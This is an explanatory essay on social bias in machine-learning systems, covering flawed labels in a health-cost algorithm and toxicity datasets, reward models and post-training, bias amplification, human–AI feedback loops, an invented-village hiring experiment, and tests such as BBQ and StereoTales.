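A label can also accurately record the wrong thing. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. To find these patients, many use commercial software that predicts how much each person's care will cost. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compares the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital with the scores that one such product gave them. Outside researchers can rarely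 make this comparison for a commercial system.

The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without this gap. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

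The software predicted cost well, but this led it to underestimate Black patients' needs, because less money was spent on them than on White patients with the same illnesses. On average, Black patients in the sample cost 12% more per year than White patients but had 58% more active chronic illnesses. They went to emergency departments nearly twice as often and had fewer ordinary outpatient visits. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* lists access to care, insurance, referrals and the responsiveness of doctors among the things that cost reflects. Prejudice may have affected some of these, but the scores could come out this way without anyone at the software company holding any view about Black patients.

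Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own national data, covering more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic conditions, and this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The result is encouraging because it required neither new patients nor a new kind of model.

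A later paper, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, shows that the choice of inputs matters as well as the choice of label. When the label is a flawed stand-in, extra information about a person can make the program better at predicting the label but worse at finding what its users want. For example, a patient's distance from the nearest clinic might help to predict low spending and so lower the score of someone who is seriously ill.

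### Toxicity labels and African American English

Companies that want software to detect abuse pay people to judge example tweets. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of labelled tweets that researchers often use to train such software, one with about 25,000 tweets and the other with about 100,000. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English (which Deas and colleagues call African American Language). This likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

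The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Of the tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. Of the tweets that the workers had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, the second classifier wrongly passed as harmless 30.5% of those in the English more typical of white users and 4.2% of those in African American English.

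Ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. The first classifier matched the workers' labels on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and on only 87.5% of the others. Together with the error rate above, this implies that the workers had labelled at least 87% of the African American English tweets in the test data as offensive, so a program could score well by flagging almost all of them. Besides the workers' judgments, the way the tweets were chosen contributed to the problem. The makers of that collection had searched for terms from a database of hate speech, and some of those terms are friendly or neutral when Black speakers use them with one another.

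Sap and colleagues tested the workers' influence in a separate experiment. They showed 1,351 tweets to new groups of crowd workers, about three quarters of them white. Workers given no further information said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% among workers who saw a note about the dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the writer's likely race. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. But the tweets had not changed, so the original labels must have depended partly on what the workers assumed or failed to consider.

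Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found a bias against African American English in all five, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely than others to label African American English toxic, and less likely to label anti-Black language toxic. A filter trained on these raters' labels could silence the Black users it was meant to protect and let through abuse directed at them.

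### How ratings steer a chatbot

The people who compare a chatbot's answers during post-training are also expressing a taste. They can't rate every answer that the model produces while it trains, so engineers use their comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which predicts what the raters would prefer. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y), the reward. Engineers usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

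P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

and adjust the reward model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 60% of raters prefer A, the best fit is a reward for A that is 0.41 higher than the reward for B. The number contains no information about who the 60% were.

The chatbot then trains to produce answers with high rewards. Engineers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, because otherwise it can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. With this penalty, the ideal result of training is

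new odds of A against B = old odds × exp([r(x, A) − r(x, B)] / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model is three times as likely to call the nurse in a story "she" as "he". If the raters don't care about the pronoun, the two rewards are equal and the odds remain 3 to 1. If the "she" version gets a reward one unit lower and β is 1, the odds fall to about 1.1 to 1, but if it gets a reward one unit higher they rise to about 8 to 1. Real training only approximates this. Still, the formula makes it clear why a stereotype that raters never notice can survive post-training, and why their own preferences can weaken or strengthen one.

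*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models. To measure the opinions reflected in their rewards, the study gave each model a survey question with every possible answer, converted the rewards into probabilities, and compared these with how people had answered. Overall agreement with people in one data set ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the models, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

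The models differed less in which groups they matched best. Their rankings of 60 American demographic groups had an average correlation of 0.67, and the best match was with people from the South who had less formal education. This is surprising because Santurkar and colleagues had found that chatbots tuned on human feedback leaned towards liberal, educated and better-off people. It may be because a reward model with weak preferences gives similar probabilities to every answer, and so resembles any group whose members disagree a lot. Yang's measure doesn't separate this from real agreement with the group's views, so her results are better evidence that reward models lean the same way than of which way they lean.

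The results on stereotypes varied more. A question in the BBQ test describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing after an explosion and asks who planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown", because the question doesn't give enough information to tell. Two of the seven models tended to reward the stereotyped answers on this test, while two others tended to reward "unknown". On StereoSet, the collection of sentences that Yahia and colleagues also used, the model Ultra RM gave higher rewards to stereotyped continuations for every kind of group, and another model did so for racial groups, although both had done well on BBQ. Several other models seemed to reward a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant remark about a dog about equally, so they may have shown no bias only because they couldn't process the question well enough.

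Yang also tried to correct the models by adding descriptions of the people whose views they should represent. This changed very little, and on StereoSet it made two models more likely to reward stereotypes. She gathered most of her data between July and September 2024, from models that are now old, and did not use those models to train chatbots. Her work shows that reward models can favour stereotypes, but not how much of this bias would reach a chatbot's users.

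### What post-training does to prejudice

Researchers can follow a bias from the corpus to the finished chatbot only if the developers publish everything. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, did this for OLMo 7B, a model with seven billion parameters. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents from its training corpus and counted how often the occupation appeared in a sentence with male or female words. Female words were more common for only 28 of the occupations. They then had the base model and two post-trained versions write more than three million texts about people in these jobs.

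The base model largely reproduced the corpus's proportions of men and women, with slightly fewer women. The first post-trained version, which had learned from example answers, was more balanced. The second had also learned from comparisons between answers, and it wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. The preferred answers in its training data were more balanced between the sexes than the rejected ones, which may explain part of the change.

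The stereotypes about jobs remained, however. Based on the scores that Thaler and colleagues give, roughly 93% of the people in the base model's texts about construction were men, compared with roughly 73% in those of the second post-trained version. In healthcare support, the base model's texts were almost evenly balanced, while about 87% of the workers in the post-trained version's texts were women. Multiplying the odds of a woman by between five and seven would produce both changes. The formula above predicts this pattern if the ratings favour women by a similar amount in both kinds of job. Construction becomes less stereotyped and healthcare support more so, and the gap between their shares of women widens from about 43 to about 60 percentage points. Jobs in science and engineering moved further. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers gave the base model unfinished sentences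 but asked the post-trained versions questions, and they left out texts that mentioned both sexes or neither.

The comparisons used for that second version came from UltraFeedback, a data set rated by OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of people. Ultra RM, the reward model that favoured stereotypes throughout StereoSet, was trained partly on the same ratings. The same set of ratings can therefore lead a chatbot to mention more women and a reward model to favour stereotyped sentences.

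Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had tuned them on different collections of instructions and example answers. In a method they call *cross-tuning*, they trained each base model on both collections, repeating each combination three times with different random seeds. Biases that come from pretraining should be similar in models that share a base, while those that come from the instructions should be similar in models tuned on the same collection.

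They measured 32 biases, mostly errors of judgement such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question affects the answer. The list also included stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group. The models resembled each other more when they shared a base. Sorting them by base scored 0.104 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how cleanly items fall into groups, compared with 0.028 for sorting by instructions and 0.014 for sorting at random. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

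Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that it matters more than the choice of instructions. A score of 0.104 means the groups overlap a great deal, and the two main base models differ in size and design as well as in pretraining data. Some of the biases were also nearly absent before tuning. On one test of whether a believable conclusion distorts the judgement of an argument, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original tuning, and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. Most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction of their base, so pretraining seems to have determined the direction of the bias, while tuning made it appear. Hardly any of the 32 biases concern social groups, and the experiment did not include training on ratings.

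Post-training can remove, add or hide bias. It removed some bias from texts about builders but added some to texts about care assistants, and it also added an age bias discussed in the section on discrimination. Much of the apparent removal may be hiding. When Yahia and colleagues transplanted internal states between base and post-trained models, they found that the stored associations were largely unchanged. A model that writes politely about a group may still rely on such associations when it makes a decision about a member of that group. Which effect is largest probably depends on what the raters happened to notice.

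### Whether careful labelling would be enough

Engineers could reply that these are all cases of bad labels, and that the remedy is better labels. Changing the label in the hospital software removed most of the measured bias, which supports this view. So does the experiment in which a note about dialect made workers less likely to call a tweet offensive.

However, someone has to notice that a label is bad, and the usual checks don't help much. Engineers test a model on examples they have set aside, whose labels come from the same source as the rest. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, points out that a model trained on tainted labels will therefore pass, just as the toxicity classifier matched the labels on 94% of the African American English tweets. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that health costs would have passed conventional tests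 of validity as a label. Better tools may help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested whether software could identify the distorted cost label from only 1,024 patient records. But those records also contained counts of chronic conditions, which gave the researchers a better measure to compare the costs with.

Often there is no better source of labels than human judgement. A hospital can count illnesses, but an employer can't observe how the people it rejected would have performed. As Barocas notes, nobody knows what the outcomes would have been without discrimination. People also disagree about which language is offensive, and their disagreement follows their beliefs, so it isn't clear what a correct label would be. An engineer who wants careful labels has to decide whose judgement to use. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*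 (2022) warns that instructions drawing raters' attention to a writer's race may feed their biases instead of suppressing them.

Even perfect labels do not guarantee a fair model. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that a classifier could still learn to connect African American English with abuse if the two occur together in its examples. Similarly, if the word "gay" appears mostly in insults, the classifier might flag a man who says he is gay, even if every insult was labeled correctly. The remedy is to add harmless examples or change how the model trains, rather than to correct the labels.

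Accurate data can also put a racial group at a disadvantage. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit and found that one of the best predictors was how far they lived from work. The label was accurate, since it recorded only whether someone quit, and the pattern was real. But American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so an employer who preferred people living nearby could end up excluding most applicants of one race. Evolv decided not to use the information, though other companies did. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to determine how closely a useful predictor must be tied to a protected group before it becomes a worry.

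## Why a model can be more prejudiced than its data

Models absorb a society's associations from text and labels. Many show these associations at roughly the strength they had in the data, but some show them more strongly. In a recent experiment, language models came to favour some groups over others although nobody had ever written anything about those groups.

### Amplification and reproduction

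*Amplification* occurs when a model's output shows a stronger group association than its training data does. Suppose 70% of the surgeons in a corpus are men. A model reproduces the association if 70% of the surgeons in its stories are men, amplifies it if 85% are, and dampens it if 60% are.

Amplification is measured against the training data, not against equal treatment. As the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains, a program that predicts a label at different rates for men and women amplifies nothing if those rates match the ones in its training data. A program that perfectly copied a prejudiced employer's decisions would have zero amplification but would still be unfair.

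Many studies compare a model with the world instead of with its training data. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* does this for American hospital managers. Men hold 73.2% of the chief executive posts, but they made up 100% of the chief executives drawn by OpenAI's DALL-E, 96% of those by Midjourney and 68% of those by Google's Imagen. DALL-E and Midjourney exaggerated the share of men, but they may have matched their training images if those images already showed too many men. In all four jobs studied, Imagen's pictures were closer to an even split than reality was, so Google may have tuned it that way.

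### Always giving the likeliest answer

The simplest cause of amplification is the way software turns a model's probabilities into answers. Suppose that 70% of a role's mentions in the corpus are of men, and that a model has learned this proportion exactly. If the software draws each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, which engineers call *sampling*, it writes "he" 70% of the time. If it always takes the same model's most probable answer, it writes "he" 100% of the time.

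A setting called *temperature* covers the range in between. A temperature of T changes the odds of one answer against another as follows:

new odds = old odds^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the odds don't change. At 0.7, odds of 7 to 3 become about 3.4 to 1, and the share of "he" rises from 70% to 77%. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%.

Choosing the most likely answer makes sense if the aim is to be right as often as possible. If 70% of the people in a role are men, someone who has to guess a person's sex with no other clue is right 70% of the time by always guessing "man", but only 58% of the time by guessing "man" in 70% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So when the input gives little information, a model judged by accuracy, the usual measure of success, scores better by amplifying the imbalance in its data.

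*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an extreme case of this effect. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition program to decide whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. When the labels were assigned at random, with 53% of them "more sad", the program answered "more sad" every time. When nearly all the labels were correct and errors had raised the share of "more sad" to 53%, it gave that answer 53% of the time. The program did not exaggerate the slight bias in the labels when the faces helped it predict them.

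### Pictures of cooking

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "bias amplification" and the first measure of it in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a program to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the program's descriptions of new images from the same collection. (The paper's abstract instead gives the gaps between women's share and men's, which are 33% and 68%.) Across 212 activities, the bias grew by 5 percentage points on average, although fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

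The program scored each combination of activity and person and chose the highest. If a photograph showed an indistinct figure at a stove, the stove made "woman" the safer guess. Zhao and colleagues then added a constraint that kept the predicted share of men in each activity close to the share in the training data. This reduced the average amplification by 40.5% and barely reduced accuracy, but the program still labeled only 20% of the cooks as men.

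Four years later, *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) described several faults in the measure. One was that it counted an object as "male" whenever men made up more than half of the people pictured with it. In the second image collection Zhao's team used, men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens but about 71% of the people overall, so ovens were associated with women. The trained program strengthened that association, but the old measure recorded the change as a reduction in bias.

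The old measure also didn't distinguish between wrongly predicting a keyboard because an image shows a man and wrongly predicting a man because it shows a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky found that the program had predicted too few keyboards in images of men. The apparent amplification came from its predictions of sex, since it labeled 78% of the people with keyboards as men when only 70% were. Repairing the keyboard detector would therefore not have fixed the problem.

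Their replacement measures each direction separately. For the influence of a group a on a prediction t, it is

BiasAmp = average over all pairs (a, t) of ± [P(program predicts t | a) − P(t | a)]

The sign is plus for pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance, and minus for the others. If 75% of the women and 25% of the men in a collection are painting, and the program labels 90% of the women as painting but labels the men correctly, the women contribute 0.15 and the men 0. The score is the average, 0.075. A program that makes no mistakes always scores zero, so reducing amplification does not conflict with accuracy, whereas some other standards of fairness do.

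Wang and Russakovsky also noticed that the program labelled 75.6% of the images "man", though only 71.2% showed men. They moved the cut-off between the two answers so that the share labelled "man" was about the same as in the data. By Zhao's own measure, the average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas Zhao's constraint had reduced it only to 0.021. Nearly all the measured amplification in that collection had come from where the programmers set the cut-off, which is much easier to change than a corpus.

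### When amplification occurs

Real photographs differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, so *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) used an artificial problem. The researchers randomly divided small images of objects into two classes and inverted some of them, like photographic negatives. Inverted and normal images served as the two "groups". The researchers could set the exact bias in the data by inverting more images in one class than in the other.

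The trained programs consistently amplified a moderate bias in the data, but had nothing to amplify when the data was unbiased. Very small and very large programs tended to amplify bias more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suspect that a small program has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, while a large one can use the group as an extra clue to make its predictions more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Having very little data also reduced it, presumably because the program then failed to learn the bias.

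Amplification was strongest early in training, when the program was already accurate on images whose group was typical of their class but very inaccurate on the rest. Inversion, which defined the group, was easy to see and the objects were hard to recognise, so the program began by judging the class from the group. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the program had to predict inversion and the object was the group, it dampened the bias early in training. In a further test, they blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group, and amplification appeared mainly when the group picture was more visible.

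If this carries over to hiring, it is worrying, because it is easier to tell a person's probable sex from a first name than to judge their competence from anything on a résumé. But Hall and colleagues tested only image recognition with two classes and two groups, and they say language models need separate study.

### A mismatch between prompts and captions

Some apparent amplification disappears when researchers compare like with like. Stable Diffusion, a program that draws pictures from written prompts, learned from images and captions that anyone can search, so Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could compare the share of women in the model's pictures of 62 occupations with their share in the training images. At first the model seemed to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 percentage points on average. For example, women were 25%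 of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those the model drew.

However, the researchers' prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", did not mention sex, while about 60% of the captions did. Caption writers mention a person's sex more often when it is unexpected. They mentioned it for 68% of the images of female mechanics, compared with 30% of the images of male mechanics. The same reporting bias makes "male nurse" a more common phrase than "female nurse". Among the engineers whose captions did not mention sex, only 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

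When Seshadri and colleagues left out captions that mentioned sex, the average amplification fell to 8.66 points. It fell to 4.35 when they also chose captions worded like the prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68, or to 2.05 if they used only captions that didn't mention sex. The model had mostly reproduced what was in its data for each kind of wording.

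The training procedure is therefore mostly not to blame, but a person who types "engineer" still gets men in nine out of ten pictures. Users write short prompts, and for short prompts the training data are more lopsided than they are as a whole. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people actually write. Even small changes in wording affected the gender balance. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

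The result also makes other claims of amplification less certain, because few researchers can search the training data of a commercial model, let alone match it to their prompts.

### Age and gender online

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), the largest recent study in this area, has that limitation. It examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women consistently looked younger than men, although US census data show no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce. The gap was widest for well-paid and prestigious occupations. In GPT-2 Large, an older language model, the more strongly a social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other models showed similar patterns.

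The researchers also had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names, chosen to be equally familiar and to suggest the same age. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men in the same occupation, with almost a year less experience. When it later scored the résumés, it rated older men highest.

Guilbeault and colleagues call this amplification, but they compared the models with the census rather than with the text the models were trained on. The web exaggerates women's youth, so a model that copied the web faithfully would do so too. Their study is strong evidence that the corpus distorts society, but it does not show whether ChatGPT adds to the distortion.

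### Model output as training data

A bias can also grow if a model's output affects what later models learn. People publish AI-generated text and pictures on the web, and crawlers collect them for the next training corpus. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024) warns that this will perpetuate and reinforce the biases in today's models, although it measured existing models and did not track bias across successive generations.

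A model can perpetuate a bias without reinforcing it. If a model writes "he" in 70% of cases, as its corpus does, adding its text to the next corpus leaves the share at 70%. The bias grows only if each model writes "he" more often than its corpus does. At the temperature of 0.7 from the earlier example, if every new model learns only from the output of the one before, the share of "he" rises from 70% to 77%, 85%, 92%, 97% and then 99%. If half of every new corpus is still human text, the share settles at about 78% in the corpus and about 86% in the output.

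Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, trained models on their predecessors' output and found that rare content tends to disappear first. The damage was minor when they kept a tenth of the original human data. They did not measure prejudice, but one would expect unusual combinations, such as a female mechanic, to disappear early.

The loop can also run the other way. The post-trained version of OLMo that Thaler and colleagues tested wrote about women more often than men in most occupations, and such text would increase the share of women in the next training corpus. Whether the web becomes more or less stereotyped therefore depends partly on how companies tune the most widely used models.

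Models may even pick up biases from text that describes them as errors. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that ChatGPT and the Chinese model Qwen followed the crowd in economic choices even when the prompt made clear that the crowd's behaviour did not reflect people's preferences. They suggest that models could learn to behave in biased ways from scientific papers about human biases. Their experiments didn't concern social groups, but training corpora also contain many studies of prejudice, which could have the same effect.

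### People who take on a system's bias

In the other loop, a model makes its users more biased. In the main experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged 53% of the sets "more sad", when 50% were. A program trained on their answers classified 65% as "more sad". Another 50 people then judged each set themselves before seeing the program's answer. They started without a bias, but by the last part of the experiment, their own answers were "more sad" for 61% of the sets.

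This did not happen when people learned from other people. One reason is that the human answers were less biased than the program's. Another is that participants gave the program's answers more weight. They changed their own answer in 33% of the cases where the program disagreed with them, compared with 11% where a person did. When the researchers presented the program as a person, or people as a program, the participants ended up at about 55% in both cases, so the answers and the label each had some effect.

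In a separate task about moving dots, an accurate program improved people's judgement as much as a biased one distorted it. But participants believed the accurate program had influenced them more, and people can hardly correct for an influence they don't notice.

Besides judgements of whether faces looked sad, Glickman and Sharot tested a judgement about social groups. They asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants who viewed some of these pictures became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, while participants who viewed abstract patterns did not. Guilbeault and colleagues got a similar result with Google Images. They had people search for an occupation, choose a picture and guess the age of the occupation's members. Compared with a comparison group,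 people guessed 1.75 years younger if they had chosen a picture of a woman and 0.64 years older if they had chosen a picture of a man.

In a larger study of hiring, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI systems that favoured particular races. The University of Washington reports that participants showed little bias without recommendations but mirrored the system's bias when they received them. This matters because companies often present a human reviewer as the safeguard against a biased program.

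These experiments cover half of the loop. None of them trained a new program on the judgements of people influenced by an earlier one, so it isn't known how strong the effect would be after several rounds. It also isn't known how long the effect lasts, because the experiments measured beliefs soon after exposure.

### Four invented groups

In all the cases so far, the model's data could have contained at least a slight association. Wu, Liu and colleagues removed that possibility in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025). The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, presented the paper at a machine-learning conference in July 2026.

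In one experiment, about 15 language models each act as a hiring consultant in an invented town, whose residents come from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The 20 jobs fall into four types, based on how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors, for example, are high on both and janitors low on both. In each of 40 rounds, the model is given one vacancy and one applicant from each village, with no other information about the applicants. It recommends one, is told whether that person suited the job, and earns a point if so. In the standard version, every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, but the model isn't told this.

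Although the villages had no differences for the models to learn, the models soon sorted them into different kinds of work. On a scale where 2 means that each village is confined to its own type of job, people who played the game in an earlier study scored 0.84. The models scored about 65% higher on average, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83.

The explanation is too little exploration. Anyone who makes repeated choices has to divide them between options that have worked and options that might work better. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) had already proposed that people can form false stereotypes by settling too soon on options that have worked. Suppose a player keeps hiring doctors from the same village until one of them fails. Each type of job comes up about ten times in a game. The chance that the first nine hires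 all succeed is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so in about two games out of five, all ten jobs would go to one village and the player would never find out that the other villages were just as good.

The player loses no points by this, because all the applicants are equally good. Repeating what works is a sensible policy for someone rewarded for each success, and the harm falls only on the applicants who never get a chance. This may be why the more capable models in the study sorted more strongly. They draw firmer conclusions from early results, and Wu and colleagues note that such models do better on the usual bias tests, in which the model gives one answer at a time.

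To check whether the invented names already reminded the models of something, Wu and colleagues gave five of the models single vacancies with no earlier results, with 400 decisions for each way of asking. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, so the models had very little preference at the start. The success rate also mattered, as the explanation predicts. When only 10% of hires succeeded, the player kept failing and having to try someone else, and GPT-4o's choices were close to random. With more realistic success rates, which varied between jobs, its score was 0.60 if it reasoned in writing first and 0.82 if it did not.

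The models cannot have absorbed a preference for Aimas as doctors, so absorption isn't the only way a model comes to treat groups unequally. Removing every stereotype from a corpus would not have prevented this result. But the habits behind it may well come from training, such as generalising readily from a few cases and assuming that people from one village are alike. The set-up also encouraged these habits, since the applicants differed only by village.

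It is less clear that the models formed a prejudice. A player can go on hiring Aimas as doctors without any low opinion of Tufas. But in some games a model stopped recommending Aimas as doctors after one failed and gave them jobs as janitors instead, which comes closer to an unwarranted negative belief about a group. Such a belief would also be hard to correct in practice, because a player who no longer hires Aimas as doctors gets no new evidence about how well they do that job. Real employers take much longer than these models to learn whether a hire was good. A model can also build on earlier results only if it has a record of them.

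More information about the applicants helped. In a version about settling refugees in Canadian cities, details of each person's age and education lowered the score by 0.70 on average, while hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. But tattoo shape alone helped about as much as age alone, so part of the benefit may come from having any information besides ethnicity.

Telling the models to be fair, or that the town valued diversity, had a limited effect. A bonus for variety worked far better. It was largest for the first person hired from a village for a given type of job and shrank with each further one. With this bonus, almost all the models spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would have done. But when Wu and colleagues made the groups differ in their success at particular jobs, as real groups may because of their schooling, for instance, the bonus lowered the number of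 successful hires. An employer would not normally know in advance whether the groups differed in this way.

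## The difference between knowing a stereotype and relying on it

A model that played the hiring consultant could keep choosing doctors from one invented village without any opinion of the other three. Conversely, a model can contain a detailed account of a prejudice and never act on it. Many tests of bias can't distinguish such a model from one that treats people unfairly.

### Representing, expressing and relying

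A model *represents* a stereotype if it can report that people believe it. It *expresses* the stereotype if the stereotype shapes what it writes, for instance if it repeatedly makes the bankers in its stories Jewish. It *relies on* the stereotype if the stereotype changes its judgement about someone, for instance if it flags a bank transfer as suspicious because the sender's surname is Horowitz.

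A historian of antisemitism might use a model to sort newspaper pages from the 1930s. The model has to recognise that an octopus wrapped around a globe can stand for a Jewish conspiracy, and that "international bankers" often means Jews. It represents these tropes in more detail than most antisemites could. If the same model also marks student essays, and gives a student named Cohen the same grade as one named Miller for the same essay, it doesn't rely on these tropes when it grades.

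The case shows that the definition of expression needs to be narrower: a model expresses a stereotype only when its text takes the stereotype for granted. The historian's model often includes antisemitic tropes in its summaries, but it attributes them to the newspapers, so it does not express them in this sense.

A model can rely on a stereotype without being able to describe it or writing anything that expresses it. Amazon's résumé models gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's", though they produced only scores and could not have described what anyone believes about women.

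Each of the three needs its own test. For representation, a researcher can simply ask the model what people say about a group. For expression, the researcher has the model write many texts in which it is free to choose the details, and counts them. For reliance, the researcher presents the same case twice and changes only the sign of group membership:

reliance = J(e, g) − J(e, h)

Here J is the model's average judgement, e is the evidence about the person, and g and h are the two groups. The historian's model should score zero when e is an essay and g and h are surnames. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) sorts research in a similar way, into word associations, generated text and decisions.

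A study by Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead contrasts with the historian's model. Jeffay (2026) reports in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* that the researchers had ChatGPT list 126 typically Jewish names and 126 others, and write a short biography for each. They then removed the names and every reference to religion, and asked a different model to rate the characters. It rated those who had started with Jewish names as more competent, privileged and dominant, but less warm and likeable.

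The second model could not see which characters were supposed to be Jewish, so the difference must lie in the biographies. This is good evidence that the first model expressed a stereotype in texts that never mention Jews, but weaker evidence that it relied on one. The biographies included jobs and places of residence, so a character may have seemed privileged only because the first model had given him a well-paid job.

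### Near-perfect scores on BBQ

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is one of the tests that AI companies cite most often. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of expert-checked multiple-choice questions in nine demographic categories. An ambiguous question, like the earlier one about the Christian, the Muslim and the explosion, doesn't establish which of two people did something, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version adds a sentence that makes the answer clear, and the model has to give that answer even if it goes against the stereotype.

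*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) quotes a score of 99.7% on this test for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A poor score would be alarming, because it would mean that the model fills gaps in the evidence with stereotypes, but a near-perfect score tells us much less. A model can answer every ambiguous question correctly by choosing "unknown" whenever the text doesn't give the answer, whatever it associates with either group. The questions also name the two groups side by side, which makes them easy to recognise as a test of prejudice. They have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training.

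Many real decisions don't offer "unknown" as an option. Someone with one vacancy and two applicants has to choose between them. And two of Yang's reward models did well on BBQ but still favoured stereotypes on StereoSet.

### 650,000 stories

Le Jeune and colleagues, who mostly work at the AI-testing company Giskard, published StereoTales in May 2026 to measure the expression of stereotypes directly. They asked 23 models for stories of about 200 words. Each prompt combined one of 79 characteristics of the main character, such as being Jewish, rural or retired, with one of 36 situations, such as going to a concert or robbing a grocery store. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages by hand. Across all models and languages, the combinations come to 654,120 stories.

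Three small language models then read each story and recorded the character's age, religion, education, job and so on, with "unknown" for anything the text didn't reveal. When the researchers checked 30 stories, the recorded values contradicted their own reading in 4.8% of cases.

To find out which characteristics went together, they computed a statistic called *lift*:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

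The lift is the share of characters with trait b among those with characteristic a, divided by the share among all the characters compared. The prompts covered six religious categories (one of them for atheists and agnostics), with 360 stories per category from each model. As an invented example, suppose that 216 of one model's 2,160 characters in these stories work in business, finance or law, including 90 of the 360 Jewish characters. The share is 25% for the Jewish characters and 10% overall, so the lift is 2.5. The share in the other five categories is 7%, so a Jewish character is actually about three and a half times as likely as the others to have such a job.

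Le Jeune and colleagues kept an association if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. This misses some strong associations, because the lift can never reach 2 for a trait that more than half of all characters share. If 55% of the characters are men, the association between farmers and men has a lift of only 1.8 even when the model makes every farmer a man.

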